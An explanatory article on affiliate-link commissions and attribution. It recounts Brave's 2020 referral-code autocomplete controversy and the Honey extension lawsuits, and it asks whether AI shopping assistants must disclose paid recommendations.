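# Undisclosed affiliate links in browsers, and whether AI assistants must label paid recommendations

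## How affiliate links pay, and what a user agent is

An affiliate link is a web link carrying a code that earns its owner a commission if the visitor buys something or signs up. Reviewers, bloggers and coupon sites use these links to make money from the shops they send people to. The maker of a browser, shopping extension or AI assistant can collect the same commission when people shop through its software, often without their knowledge. The question of whether the maker should tell them first came up with browsers and extensions. It now applies to AI assistants because chatbots are becoming shopping agents. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that roughly 23 percent of consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025, and that major companies are already testing sponsored content in AI products. An assistant can also do more for a paying seller than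 a browser can, since it picks the products, describes them and may handle the purchase.

### From the click to the commission

In an affiliate programme, a shop, called the merchant, pays affiliates for sales that follow from their links to it. A network usually issues the links, records clicks and passes on payments, though Amazon runs its own programme. Customers see almost none of this. Edelman and Brandi (2014), in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*, explain the appeal for merchants. A merchant generally pays for a banner ad as soon as a website displays it, and for a search ad as soon as someone clicks on it, but pays an affiliate, perhaps $5 or 10 percent of the sale, only when a purchase follows. Because merchants seem to owe nothing for links that produce no sales, they take on thousands of affiliates they have never met.

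The referral code is the part of an affiliate link that identifies whom the merchant should pay. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for how browsers request pages, divides a web address into a part that identifies the server and a part that identifies what the browser is requesting from it. The second part consists of a path and sometimes a "query" after a question mark. Referral codes are commonly in the query. For example, the invented addresses `shop.example/grinder` and `shop.example/grinder?ref=beanblog` lead to the same shop and usually to the same page about a coffee grinder, but the second also lets the shop know that "beanblog" sent the visitor. Amazon's *Associates Program Policies* require affiliates to put their ID, or "tag", in the address of every link in this way. Amazon also issues sub-tags so that affiliates can compare how their links perform,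 but it forbids them to assign a sub-tag to an individual visitor in order to monitor that person.

Cranmer, in *How Affiliate Tracking Works and Why Sales Go Missing*, a guide for the affiliate network Awin, breaks the rest of the process into four steps:

1. The customer clicks. The click passes through the network, which logs it, attaches a unique click ID to the address and sends the browser on to the shop.
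2. A cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser and can read again later, records which programme the click belongs to and when it happened.
3. The customer buys something while the cookie is still valid. A tag on the order confirmation page reports the order to the network.
4. The network matches the order to the click. The shop checks that the customer has not cancelled or returned the goods, and the affiliate gets its commission.

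The cookie usually stays valid for 30 days. Amazon allows only 24 hours, or less if the customer places an order or clicks another affiliate's link sooner. An item added to the cart during that session can still earn a commission if the customer completes the order within 89 days of the click. The purchase need not be the product in the link, so the affiliate is in effect paid for bringing in a customer. Snyder and Kanich's *No Please, After You* gives the example of a film reviewer who links to a film on Amazon. A reader clicks the link and buys several items, and the reviewer earns a commission on all of them.

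Affiliates can still be credited for a sale when cookies are blocked. The shop's server can save the click ID from the address and report the order directly. Cranmer reports that in an Awin study of 25,000 sales, 22 percent of the tracked conversions were visible only because of this server-to-server reporting. Some programmes also credit whoever issued the voucher code the customer typed at checkout.

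Commission rates vary by product. Amazon's U.S. *Associates Program Standard Commission Income Statement* lists 1 percent for groceries, 3 percent for furniture, 4.5 percent for kitchen goods and 10 percent for luxury beauty products. Gift cards earn nothing. Amazon calculates the commission on what it receives after deductions such as tax and shipping.

### One sale, two referrers

Suppose a coffee grinder costs $100, ignoring tax and shipping, and the shop pays a 5 percent commission. On Monday a shopper reads a long comparison of grinders on a review site, clicks the reviewer's link to the shop and leaves without buying. By Thursday she has decided to buy the grinder, so she searches for a discount and clicks a link on a coupon site. The link takes her back to the same shop, and the coupon site's cookie replaces the reviewer's. She finds no discount and pays $100, and the shop owes a $5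 commission.

Under last-click attribution, the whole commission goes to whoever's code was recorded last before the purchase. The coupon site therefore gets the $5, and the reviewer, who persuaded the buyer, gets nothing. The table compares this outcome with those of three other routes to the same sale.

| How the shopper reached the shop | Shopper pays | Reviewer gets | Coupon site gets | Shop keeps |
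|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed the shop's address, no code | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Reviewer's link only | $100 | $5 | $0 | $95 |
| Reviewer's link, then the coupon site's | $100 | $0 | $5 | $95 |
| Coupon site's link only, having already decided to buy | $100 | $0 | $5 | $95 |

The shopper pays the same price in every case, so her receipt gives her no reason to ask who earned a commission. If the coupon site's click replaces the reviewer's, the reviewer loses $5. If the shopper had already decided to buy and no reviewer was involved, the shop loses $5 on a sale it would have made anyway. Snyder and Kanich describe the two main difficulties in running an affiliate programme as crediting the right affiliate and paying only for sales that an affiliate brought about. Last-click attribution solves neither, because it records only the order of clicks, and a link can come last either because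 it persuaded the shopper or because its owner placed it close to the checkout.

The rule is nonetheless the industry's default, and according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, it causes most of the industry's disputes. Some merchants instead split the credit among everyone who helped; an even split would give the reviewer and the coupon site $2.50 each. WooCommerce's *How Referral Tracking and Attribution Work* describes affiliate software in which each new affiliate click replaces the previous cookie, but an affiliate's coupon on the order takes priority over any link. Networks also impose stand-down rules, which bar a browser extension from replacing a code that another referrer has already set.

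An affiliate system can record a click when nobody clicked. In "cookie-stuffing", a web page loads an affiliate link invisibly, and the visitor's browser stores a cookie from a shop the visitor never meant to visit. Snyder and Kanich studied two months of web traffic from a large American public university in early 2014 and found that over a third of the affiliates in the programmes they examined did this, although honest affiliates still got the credit for most purchases. The figure is old and comes from unencrypted traffic at one university, so it is a poor guide to how common the fraud is today. Any system that treats a visit as evidence that an affiliate persuaded the customer is still vulnerable. Amazon therefore forbids affiliates to open an Amazon page in a customer's browser unless the customer clicks one of their links.

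### The browser as the user's agent

A user agent is software, such as a browser, that acts on the web on behalf of the person using it. The phrase comes from technical standards, which describe a web request as an exchange between a user agent and the server that holds the page. *The Internet is for End Users* (Nottingham, 2020), a position statement from the Internet Architecture Board, says that without such an intermediary, people would have to run each service's own program and trust it with everything on their computer. A browser instead shows the site's content and runs its code inside a confined space. The board holds that when the interests of end users conflict with those of other parties, the engineers who write internet standards should favour the users. This advice is for standards writers and does not settle how a browser company may make money.

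*User Agents* (2026), by the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lists three duties that a user agent owes its user: protection, honesty and loyalty. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above those of the company that makes the software and of anyone else. The group says a user agent may collect payment for its services, but the payment does not change whom it serves. So earning commissions does not by itself make a browser disloyal.

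The duty of honesty is more relevant to hidden commissions. When a user agent acts in ways that the user cannot easily observe, the group expects "meaningful visibility" into what it did and what resulted. Silently adding a referral code to an address seems a fair example, though the group's own closest example is a browser that persuades people to hand over account information and then quietly uses it for ad targeting. The document is a Group Note, a type of publication that neither the consortium nor its members endorse. It is good evidence of how some experienced web engineers understand the browser's job, but it is not binding.

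Ordinary users have not read any of this, but they still expect a browser to go where they send it. One reason is that a typed address identifies the server and the page, which leaves the browser nothing to choose. Another is habit, which Nottingham discusses in a later essay, *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story* (2026). For decades most software was like a screwdriver, with no purposes of its own. A word processor did what its maker promised, and people called programs that did otherwise malware. Nottingham thinks it is no longer safe to assume this of connected devices, many of which report on their owners. He regards browsers as a better case than most, because their makers negotiate the rules in open standards bodies and dissatisfied users can switch.

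A browser that adds a referral code to a typed address, as Brave did in 2020, still opens the site the person asked for. But the request it sends to the merchant credits the browser's maker with a referral, even though the user decided to visit on their own.

AI assistants fit the definition less neatly. The W3C group counts generative AI systems as user agents, alongside search engines and voice assistants, when they summarise websites, help people navigate them or act on them. Six months earlier, Nottingham had written that AI had "no well-defined user agent role", meaning that no open standard settles what an AI agent will and will not do for the person using it. Both can be right, since the Note assigns the duties and leaves others to write the detailed standards. A more basic difference is that someone who asks an assistant for "a good grinder under $100" has given it an incomplete instruction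 and wants it to fill in the rest, so going exactly where the user said is no longer a sufficient test of good conduct.

### Four things a paid intermediary can change

If the shopper's software earns money when she buys the grinder, the payment might affect who gets the commission, which page opens, which options she sees, or which option the software recommends. People who complain about such software often treat these effects as one problem, though different people lose from each.

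If only the commission changes, the shopper still buys the same grinder from the same shop at the same price. Edelman and Brandi describe "loyalty" software that sends people through an affiliate link whenever they ask for a merchant's site directly. Its supporters argue that shoppers value the rebates it offers and might switch to a competitor without them. Critics answer that merchants end up paying for visitors they would have had for free. Edelman and Brandi side with the critics, noting that the software often claimed commission on purchases by people who had never registered for the rewards and so could not receive any. The merchant and any earlier affiliate lose money directly, while the shopper suffers the smaller loss of having no say in whom her purchase supports.

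The page that opens matters more to her. Several shops may sell the same grinder, with different prices, delivery times and return policies, and if the software's maker earns more from one of them, it has a reason to send her there. People who earn commissions already do this. PPC Land cites a survey of 1,000 American online creators, published in June 2026, in which 36.4 percent chose where to send shoppers by which destination paid best, the most common factor. Software can steer a shopper far more easily when she names only a product, because a shopper who types a full address would notice arriving at the wrong shop.

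Payment can also shape the list of options. Software might leave out grinders from shops that have no affiliate programme, or put those with the highest commissions at the top. Amazon's rates illustrate the incentive. An affiliate earns about $10 when a shopper spends $100 on luxury beauty products, and about $3 when she spends it on ordinary ones. Every entry on the resulting list could be accurate, but a shopper who needs the list because she doesn't know the market would not see what was missing.

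Finally, the software might show her every suitable grinder and then advise her to buy the one that pays a commission. This is the most obvious form of steering, which means directing a user toward an option because it pays the recommender rather than because it suits the user. A skewed list or a switched destination can also steer her, but less openly. With a recommendation, the payment has influenced the judgement she asked for, and she may find the advice persuasive because it comes with reasons.

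None of the four implies the others. A reviewer can test ten grinders, pick the best, and only then add a referral code to the link, so the commission has no influence on the choice. A manufacturer can also pay a flat fee for a recommendation whose link contains no code, so inspecting the address would not reveal the payment. A referral code is therefore good evidence that someone stands to be paid, but weak evidence that the payment influenced the recommendation. US advertising guidance uses a broader term, "material connection", for any tie between a recommender and a seller that would affect how people weigh the recommendation. A label can also be too narrow. "We may earn a commission from this link" discloses the commission, but not whether the money also decided which grinders the shopper saw.

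## Brave, 2020: a referral code added to a typed address

Brave is a free, open-source browser that blocks ads and trackers by default. Its co-founder and chief executive, Brendan Eich, had earlier created the programming language JavaScript and helped found Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. Brave wanted income that did not depend on tracking people, and one source was commission from cryptocurrency companies.

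### How users found the codes

On 25 March 2020, Brave's developers merged a change named "Add Brave suggested sites" into the browser's source code, according to *Brave Web Browser Caught In Affiliate Link Controversy Prompting Fork* (Lin, 2020). The change added a list of addresses that the browser could suggest as people typed in the address bar, and some of these addresses contained Brave's referral codes. The same month, Brave partnered with Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and offered a Binance trading widget on its new tab page. People who signed up through the widget were genuine referrals.

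On 6 June, a Twitter user called Cryptonator1337 reported that typing `binance.us` into Brave led to `binance.us/en?ref=35089877`, which ends in Brave's referral code. Other users then searched Brave's public source code. The Block, in *Brave's browser has been autocompleting websites with referral codes* (2020), reported that it contained similar entries for Coinbase, another exchange, and for Ledger and Trezor, which make devices for storing cryptocurrency. Gerard (2020), in *The Brave web browser is hijacking links and inserting affiliate codes*, found that Brave also added a code to searches for "bitcoin", "eth" or "litecoin" that led to Binance.

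These commissions could be larger than the few dollars earned on a coffee grinder, because exchanges pay affiliates a share of each new customer's trading fees. Binance paid up to 20 percent of the fees from each account opened through the link, as Siddiqui reports in *Brave Browser will no longer add affiliate links*. Coinbase paid half of a new customer's fees for the first three months, according to an Android Police article excerpted in Slashdot's *Brave Browser Mistake Adds Its Referrer Code For Cryptocurrency Sites*. A customer who paid Coinbase $40 in fees during those months would have earned Brave $20.

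### What happened when the user pressed Enter

Brave explained the mechanism in a 9 June post, *On Partner Referral Codes in Brave Suggested Sites*. As a user types in the address bar, the browser lists suggestions underneath. It opens one of these, the default completion, when the user presses Enter. The rest are alternatives that the user must pick by hand.

Brave said it had meant to put referral codes only in suggestions other than the default. In its example, a user types "ledger" and the first suggestion is a Google search for that word, labelled as such, which runs when the user presses Enter. An address for a Ledger product, with Brave's code in it, is an option further down the list. But when someone typed `binance.us` in full, the browser made the address with the code the default and put the plain address third. To use the address without the code, users had to notice the addition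 and select the third item instead of pressing Enter.

The company blamed its review process, which had not checked every combination of defaults and alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation Eich had given three days earlier. He told users that the default was modelled on the codes that browsers add to search queries, and when someone questioned the word "mistake", he answered, "I never said it was accidental", as CoinDesk reported. The source code, which Lin treats as proof of intent, shows only that Brave meant to suggest addresses with codes in them, which the company never denied. Eich's words are better evidence that someone chose the default and that the mistake was one of judgement.

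Brave released a fix, version 1.9.80, on 8 June. It switched off a setting called "Show Brave suggested sites in autocomplete suggestions", which had previously been on by default. Softpedia had meanwhile told readers how to turn it off themselves. Lin describes a further code change, "Remove URLs from Brave Suggested Sites", which stopped the browser from altering typed addresses. Brave kept the idea of paid suggestions, arguing that a browser could act as a "pre-search engine" for words typed in the address bar, so that people would send less information to search companies.

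### Brave's defence

Brave apologised but argued that the error had done little harm, pointing out that the code identified Brave and not the user. The code was the same for everyone, but anyone who opened the altered address revealed to Binance that they were using Brave. Most browsers send their name to every site they visit, but Brave usually withholds it for privacy reasons, as the company mentioned in a footnote to its post. Siddiqui adds that some of the affiliate programmes let the referrer see some data about customers who sign up. Nobody has reported that Brave used such data, but its assurance about privacy did not cover what happened once a visitor opened an account.

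Engadget's *Brave privacy browser 'mistake' added affiliate links to crypto URLs* confirms that Brave took users to the correct page. The code could still affect what they saw there. Gerard notes that Coinbase's landing page showed them the message "Brave Software International invited you to try Coinbase!" For typed addresses, though, the code mainly changed who could claim a commission. The suggestions for ordinary words could have a larger effect, because someone who types "bitcoin" has not yet chosen an exchange, and a suggestion that leads to Binance may influence the choice. Brave's apology covered only the typed addresses.

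Brave's most substantial argument was its comparison with search engines. The company wrote that every browser with a major search partnership adds a code to its users' queries, and that this has been standard since Apple's Safari made a deal with Google in 2003. Ted C's *Add Yandex referral ID to search URL* records such a change to Chromium, the open-source project behind both Chrome and Brave, for searches sent to the Russian search engine Yandex. Sophos notes in *Brave CEO apologises for adding affiliate links to URLs* that Firefox also depends on income from search deals. Brave's chief technology officer, Brian Bondy, argued that his company had been more open than its rivals, because its users could see the address with the code in the list, while nothing on the screen tells people that their search will carry one.

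Bondy had a point about search codes, which few users know about, but they differ from Brave's referral code in who chose the destination. When someone types "coffee grinder" in the address bar, the browser sends the query to its default search engine, and unless the user picked that engine, the browser has brought the search company some business. Someone who types `binance.us` has already decided to visit Binance, so the browser hasn't brought Binance any business. Eich conceded this when he wrote that "a valid domain name is not a search query".

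Brave said it had confirmed with Binance that it would earn nothing from the unintended completions. That may well be right, but Brave's statement is the only public evidence for it. When CoinDesk asked Binance about the controversy, Binance's communications team referred the questions to Brave. Brave did not explain how Binance would separate these visits from those of people who had deliberately picked a suggestion, and it gave no such assurance about Coinbase, Ledger or Trezor. Nobody has published the actual revenue. Eich had earlier called it "small change", if there was any, and Sophos put it at fractions of a cent per user, which is plausible as an average if most people who type an exchange's address already have an account there.

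### What the critics objected to

Engadget's report stressed that Brave had never asked permission. Users could switch the feature off, but only if they knew what it did, and the setting's name did not mention commissions. A writer for Chain Bulletin challenged readers to go through Brave's settings and guess which one was responsible. The writer liked Brave, kept using it, and would gladly have let it earn half the fees on Binance trades if it had asked.

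Brave's staff replied that nothing had been secret. Eich said that people could see the referral code appear as they typed, and that the source code was public. Jonathan Sampson, who worked in developer relations at Brave, objected to the word "hijacking" in the comments on Gerard's article, because the browser had never altered links on web pages. Gerard answered that people who typed an address and pressed Enter had not intended to open an affiliate link. Sampson was right about the links, but most people can't tell from a string of digits that a payment is involved. Publishing the source code didn't inform ordinary users either. It had been public for more than ten weeks before the post of 6 June, and the person who raised the alarm did so after noticing a strange address. The source code was more useful afterwards, when users found the other companies in it within hours.

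According to CoinDesk, the browser also falsely signalled to Binance that Brave had referred the user. This could make Binance pay a needless commission or deprive an earlier affiliate of one, though nobody reported that an affiliate had lost out. The user had reason to object too, because the false report concerned her own visit and came from software that was supposed to act for her. One commenter on Gerard's article concluded that only the operator of the affiliate programme had any reason to be upset, which is roughly right about the money but overlooks the user.

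The reaction was sharper because Brave marketed itself as private and different from other browsers. Sophos observed that this marketing had always set Brave a higher standard, and reported that some people saw the codes as a small but unnecessary deception. Gerard, who was much harsher, saw a pattern and accused Brave of running affiliate promotions for the trading platform eToro in March 2020 without the required disclosures. Some users planned a copy of the browser without its advertising features. According to Lin, by July the project had changed its name after a legal threat over the trademark and had published no code.

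### Whether Brave kept its promises

In its post, Brave promised never to add anything to the default completion for a typed address and to clearly label any suggestions that contained referral codes.

Brave seems to have kept the first promise. There are no known reports since June 2020 of Brave adding a code to an address a user typed. Its source code is still public, so a repeat would be fairly easy to detect. In its current privacy notice, Brave describes ads in notifications, on the new tab page, in an "offer wall" and in its search results, but none in the address bar.

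The second promise is harder to check. Lightrun's *Remove "Brave" in "Show Brave suggested sites in autocomplete suggestions" description*, a copy of a Brave bug report, shows that the setting still had its old name in July 2021. Staff wanted to drop the word "Brave" from the name because the suggestions were "not actually our suggestions", and the wording they proposed did not mention payment either. There is no good evidence on whether the individual suggestions were labelled. Brave may since have removed the paid suggestions, which would leave it nothing to label. In *Auto complete suggestions. won't turn off*, a post on Brave's support forum, a user of version 1.66 listed the address-bar options as top sites, browsing history, bookmarks, quick commands and Brave's AI assistant, but not suggested sites.

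Mozilla, by comparison, openly sells suggestions in Firefox's address bar. gHacks' *Firefox Suggest* describes an early test of them in the United States. Mozilla's developer notes on a 2025 code change show that sponsored suggestions have their own setting, so a user can turn them off and keep the unpaid ones. Brave's setting in 2020 did not separate the two.

Brave still turns on some advertising features without asking. According to Sudhanshu K's *Did Brave auto-enable sponsored ads on your browser?* (2026), Brave added an "Enable Sponsored Ads" setting in September 2026 that is on by default. This does not break either promise, and the setting's name at least includes the word "Sponsored".

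### A correction without a ruling

No regulator is known to have acted against Brave over the codes. CPO Magazine's *Brave Privacy Browser Caught Automatically Adding Affiliate Links to Cryptocurrency URLs* argues that the company probably broke disclosure rules, and Gerard noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had required affiliates to disclose their commissions since 2009. Neither reported an investigation. It therefore remains undecided whether rules written for people who publish affiliate links also apply to a browser that adds a code to an address without recommending anything.

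The incident is good evidence of a norm, though not a legal precedent. Brave stood to earn money from the practice, yet it agreed within days that a browser should open a typed address without adding anything to it. It helped that anyone could demonstrate the breach by typing `binance.us`, pressing Enter and comparing the result with what they had typed.

Brave's voluntary correction also has limits as a precedent. Brave never had to open its accounts or defend the practice to a court or regulator. Nor did it visibly lose users. It had about 15 million a month in June 2020 and 109 million in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Brave blocks your ads and sells its own*, though many of the new users have probably never heard of the codes. Most importantly, Brave conceded only that it should not alter an address the user had typed. If someone typed "bitcoin" and had not yet chosen an exchange,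 Brave still claimed the right to suggest one that paid it, provided it labelled the suggestion.

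## Honey: a shopping extension accused of taking over affiliate commissions

Honey is a free browser extension (a small program that runs inside a browser) that looks for discount codes while people shop online. Ryan Hudson and George Ruan founded the company in 2012. According to Fortune (2024), a tester leaked the extension to Reddit, and it had nearly a million users by March 2014. PayPal bought Honey in 2020 for about $4 billion.

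Honey, like Brave, collects affiliate commissions on its users' visits to other companies' sites. Brave added its code when the user typed in an address, often with no other affiliate involved. Honey offers its help at checkout, when a reviewer may already have sent the shopper to the site and be due the commission. In December 2024 a New Zealand YouTuber known as MegaLag published a video accusing Honey of taking such commissions, and a week later a group of online creators sued PayPal, which owns Honey.

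### What happened at checkout

Suppose a shopper clicks a reviewer's link, puts a $100 coffee grinder in her cart and goes to pay. The reviewer's code is already in a cookie in her browser, and the reviewer expects a 5 percent commission. Honey now shows a pop-up offering to look for coupons. The *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026), which eleven creators filed against PayPal, alleges that any click on the pop-up set off the following steps:

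1. The extension opened a hidden tab in the shopper's browser, which imitated a visit referred by PayPal.
2. The shop's site accepted this as a new referral, so PayPal's code replaced the reviewer's.
3. The tab closed again within seconds.
4. The shopper paid, and the shop credited the sale to PayPal, whose code was now the most recent.

The creators call this cookie-stuffing. It differs a little from the usual kind, which involves no click, because the shopper clicked a button in a coupon tool. She did not click a link to the shop, where she had already filled her cart.

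Edelman, co-author of the 2014 study of affiliate fraud, lists four situations in which MegaLag's video showed Honey claiming the commission. In the first, the shopper asked Honey to search for coupons, whether or not it found any. In the second, she claimed a reward in Honey's own points, however small. In the third, she pressed "Got it" after Honey showed a message that it had found no deals. In the fourth, she went on to the checkout after Honey offered her a reward for paying with PayPal. The complaint adds a fifth, in which she only closed the pop-up, and alleges that this went on until at least December 2024.

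If Honey finds a $10 coupon, the shopper benefits by paying $90 for the grinder instead of $100, although PayPal receives the reviewer's commission. If Honey finds nothing, she pays full price, and her click only redirects the $5 commission from the reviewer to PayPal. Some shops pay affiliates much more, up to 40 percent of the price.

PayPal defended the practice in its first response. A spokesperson told Fortune that Honey follows industry rules, "including last-click attribution", and that it helps merchants by reducing abandoned carts and comparison shopping. Reducing comparison shopping is an odd benefit for a tool that promises shoppers a better price, because customers may not gain when they stop looking elsewhere.

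### What stand-down rules require

Last-click attribution favours extensions because they are in the browser at checkout. An extension can get the last click on almost any sale if the shopper presses one of its buttons.

Affiliate networks and merchants therefore wrote stand-down rules into their contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) summarises the creators' account of these rules, under which an extension must not pop up or otherwise seek a click that would replace another affiliate's code. Honey must leave the commission to the reviewer if the shopper arrived through the reviewer's link, but it may offer coupons and claim the commission if she typed the shop's address herself. PayPal's appeal to last-click attribution is therefore only a partial answer, because the same contracts limit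 how an extension may obtain the last click.

These rules can hurt shoppers. Read strictly, they keep Honey from offering a coupon to anyone who came through a reviewer's link, even when a working coupon exists. An extension could apply the coupon and leave the reviewer's code in place, but its maker would earn nothing from doing so. What is fair to the reviewer may not be best for the shopper, which is one reason a rule agreed between affiliates and merchants is a poor substitute for a duty to the user.

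The creators also allege that PayPal designed Honey to evade the rules selectively. According to their complaint, the extension left the existing affiliate code in place when the user seemed likely to be a tester or industry insider, and replaced it when the user seemed to be an ordinary shopper. If so, a network that tested Honey would have seen it comply. The simple check that exposed Brave's referral codes is much less useful if the software behaves differently for testers.

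### PayPal's figure of 0.1 percent

PayPal responded to this allegation in January 2026 through Hello Partner, a trade publication. According to PPC Land, a spokesperson said that the code responsible predated the acquisition and that PayPal had only recently discovered it and had switched it off. The spokesperson also said the code appeared to affect less than 0.1 percent of Honey's traffic. A PayPal executive said the company regretted the effect on its partners.

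MegaLag disputes most of this. He wrote to PayPal about the mechanism on 18 December 2025, and its lawyers replied with a cease-and-desist letter in which they called his reporting defamatory and the company's practices legal and responsible. PayPal switched the code off on 13 January, the day after the affiliate network Rakuten Advertising expelled Honey. MegaLag agrees that the first version predates the acquisition, and dates it to 2017, but he says PayPal rebuilt the system in 2021. That claim is based on his own investigation, and no court has tested it. The letter is harder for PayPal to explain, because its lawyers were defending the company's practices during the few weeks that "recently" might cover.

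The percentage depends on when PayPal measured it. Honey kept its stand-down rules on remote servers, so the company could change how many shoppers they affected without releasing a new version of the extension. MegaLag says that in 2023 Honey ignored stand-down rules for nearly everyone, and that a later change exempted many more people. A figure from the later period would be a poor estimate for the earlier one.

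PayPal said that the code touched 0.1 percent of the billions of shopping trips Honey supports each year. That is a million trips for every billion. The share could be considerably higher among trips that creators referred, because many trips involve no affiliate besides Honey and so have no commission to take. According to MegaLag, Honey logged each decision about whether to stand down. If PayPal kept those logs, the lawsuit may eventually produce a better figure than either side has offered.

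PayPal's figure covers only the code that ignored stand-down rules. The creators also complain that Honey took commissions after finding no coupon, and the figure does not measure how often that happened.

### The creators' lawsuit

The creators sued on 29 December 2024 in the federal court for northern California. PayPal tried to move the dispute into private arbitration, but Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on 7 November 2025. She dismissed the complaint on 21 November.

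Her reason was standing, which requires a plaintiff in a US federal court to show a concrete injury traceable to the defendant. PayPal argued that if the creators had lost commissions, the cause was last-click attribution, a system PayPal did not control. Freeman agreed that the creators had not shown otherwise. According to Bloomberg Law's *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025), the central problem was that the complaint did not establish that the creators "were in fact entitled to those commissions" under their contracts with merchants. It did not describe the terms of those contracts at all. Freeman also thought the creators relied on a chain of possibilities to argue that each of them had lost money.

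This failure follows from how affiliates earn their money, though it may seem technical. A reviewer may have persuaded the customer, and most people would say she deserved the commission. But her contract promises payment for a recorded click under certain conditions, and without knowing those conditions, a judge can't tell whether anyone took a commission that was hers.

Freeman allowed the creators to file a new complaint, which they did on 5 January 2026. This time they quoted their contracts. Dell, for example, pays the affiliate whose link a visitor last used to reach its site before buying. The creators also described two test purchases in which an expert clicked a Dell link belonging to Justin Tech Tips, one of the plaintiffs. Justin Tech Tips received a commission on the first purchase, made without Honey, but not on the second, which was identical except that the expert used Honey.

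One diverted sale did not show that the other ten plaintiffs had lost anything, so the complaint added a statistical simulation, which put the likelihood that each had lost a commission at 100 percent. A simplified calculation shows how the figure can be so high. If Honey takes over each sale a creator refers with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the creator loses at least one commission in *n* sales is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented rate of 1 percent and 1,000 sales, this is more than 99.99 percent. The calculation doesn't identify which sales were affected, so Honey's own logs could matter a great deal when the court considers the amount of damages.

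On 22 June 2026 Freeman let all seven claims in the new complaint proceed. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible claim, so the ruling does not find PayPal liable. PayPal can still disprove the allegations. It can also try to show that Honey's coupons produced many sales that would not otherwise have happened, but Freeman said this argument would affect the damages and not the creators' right to sue. The court has not decided whether the eleven plaintiffs may represent creators in general.

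#### Permission and disclosure

Two parts of Freeman's order are relevant to whether software must tell its user about a commission. One concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Whether someone has violated it depends largely on what access the computer's owner allowed. PayPal argued that shoppers gave Honey broad permissions when they installed it. The creators replied that PayPal got those permissions by deceiving people about what Honey was.

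Freeman agreed with PayPal that a company does not lose its permission to access a computer merely because it failed to disclose exactly how it would use that permission. The claims about access survived only on the narrower theory that shoppers had never given Honey access to the affiliate codes. A separate claim, that PayPal caused damage without authorisation, survived because shoppers had installed Honey to test coupons, not to destroy someone else's code. The hacking law therefore gives little support to a general duty to disclose commissions, though it might still forbid specific acts that go beyond what the user agreed to.

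Courts disagree about whether a shopper's click counts as consent. In March 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed computer-fraud claims over a similar extension, RetailMeNot, reasoning that shoppers had consented when they installed it and again when they used it during a purchase. Freeman thought Honey's case was different because its hidden tab allegedly opened even when the shopper only wanted to dismiss the pop-up. She was also not persuaded by PayPal's argument that the creators' codes were just short strings of characters with no value of their own, writing that banknotes could be described in much the same way.

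Freeman also considered a claim under Washington State's Consumer Protection Act, which requires some harm to the public interest. The creators argue that many shoppers use a reviewer's link because they want to reward the reviewer, and that Honey frustrated this wish without telling them. Freeman accepted this as an adequate allegation of harm to consumers. Later evidence will have to show whether shoppers care who gets the commission. If they do, a hidden change of payee harms them even when they pay the same price.

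#### Related cases and later rulings

Freeman relied on an earlier decision about Capital One, a bank that has its own shopping extension. A federal judge in Virginia ruled in June 2025 that creators could pursue several claims against the bank, including computer fraud. Capital One settled that September and, according to the Performance Marketing Association, an affiliate trade body, denied any liability. Because the case settled, the court did not decide whether the practice was lawful.

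The June order appears to be the latest ruling in the creators' case against PayPal. *In Re PayPal Honey Browser Extension Litigation*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms representing the creators, still listed it as the latest in late August 2026. But a decision in another dispute may affect the computer-fraud claims. *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Freeman's court, lifted an order against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. The court held that when such an agent visits Amazon, the user is the one accessing the site.

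PayPal might argue by analogy with the Perplexity case that whatever Honey does in a browser is the shopper's doing. The creators have a good answer, since a shopper who closes a pop-up has not asked for a hidden tab. The Perplexity case also concerns Amazon's computers, whereas the Honey case concerns the shopper's own. And the appeals court's decision may not stand, as Amazon has asked the full court to reconsider it, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

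### Why shoppers struggle to show a loss

Honey's users have had less success than the creators. In *Campbell v. Honey Science*, users in the United Kingdom sued over Honey's advertising, which promised to find "the internet's best coupons" and to apply the code with the biggest savings. They alleged that merchants who became Honey's partners could choose which coupons it showed, and that some held back their best ones. Edelman also says that merchants can limit the coupons their customers see once they join Honey and start paying it commissions. The potential class was large, since PayPal told the court that 6.8 million people in the UK had used Honey to look for savings since January 2020.

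The complaint about coupons is more serious for shoppers than the one about commissions. If a paying merchant can remove a coupon from the results, the payment affects which discounts the shopper sees, and she has no way of noticing.

The case nonetheless failed three times before Judge P. Casey Pitts, who sits in the same court as Freeman. His first ruling, the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, rejected the argument that Honey had broken a contract. He found the slogans too vague to count as an offer because they did not say what coupons users would get, how much the coupons would be worth or what conditions would apply. Mealey's *U.K. Plaintiffs' Restitution Claim For 'Honey' Discount Losses Dismissed* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he found the users were seeking damages under a California law that did not entitle them to any. On 15 June 2026, a week before Freeman's ruling for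 the creators, he dismissed the case for good.

The difference between damages and restitution explains much of the result. Damages compensate people for what they lost, while restitution makes the defendant give back what it took from them. Suppose Honey applies a $5 coupon to the $100 grinder, but the shop has kept a $15 coupon out of Honey's results. The shopper pays $95 instead of $85, and the extra $10 goes to the shop. PayPal's $4.75 commission also comes from the shop, and giving it to the shopper would neither match her loss nor return anything she had paid to PayPal.

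Pitts made essentially this objection. *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary's Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026) reports that he held that the users had received some benefit from their purchases and had failed to connect the commission they wanted back "to what they actually lost". *Judge Dismisses U.K. Citizens' Class Suit Over Deceptive Online Discount Finder* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that restitution was unavailable because Honey's commission agreements were lawful. The users also could not obtain an order changing Honey's conduct, because they had not alleged that they still used the extension or planned to.

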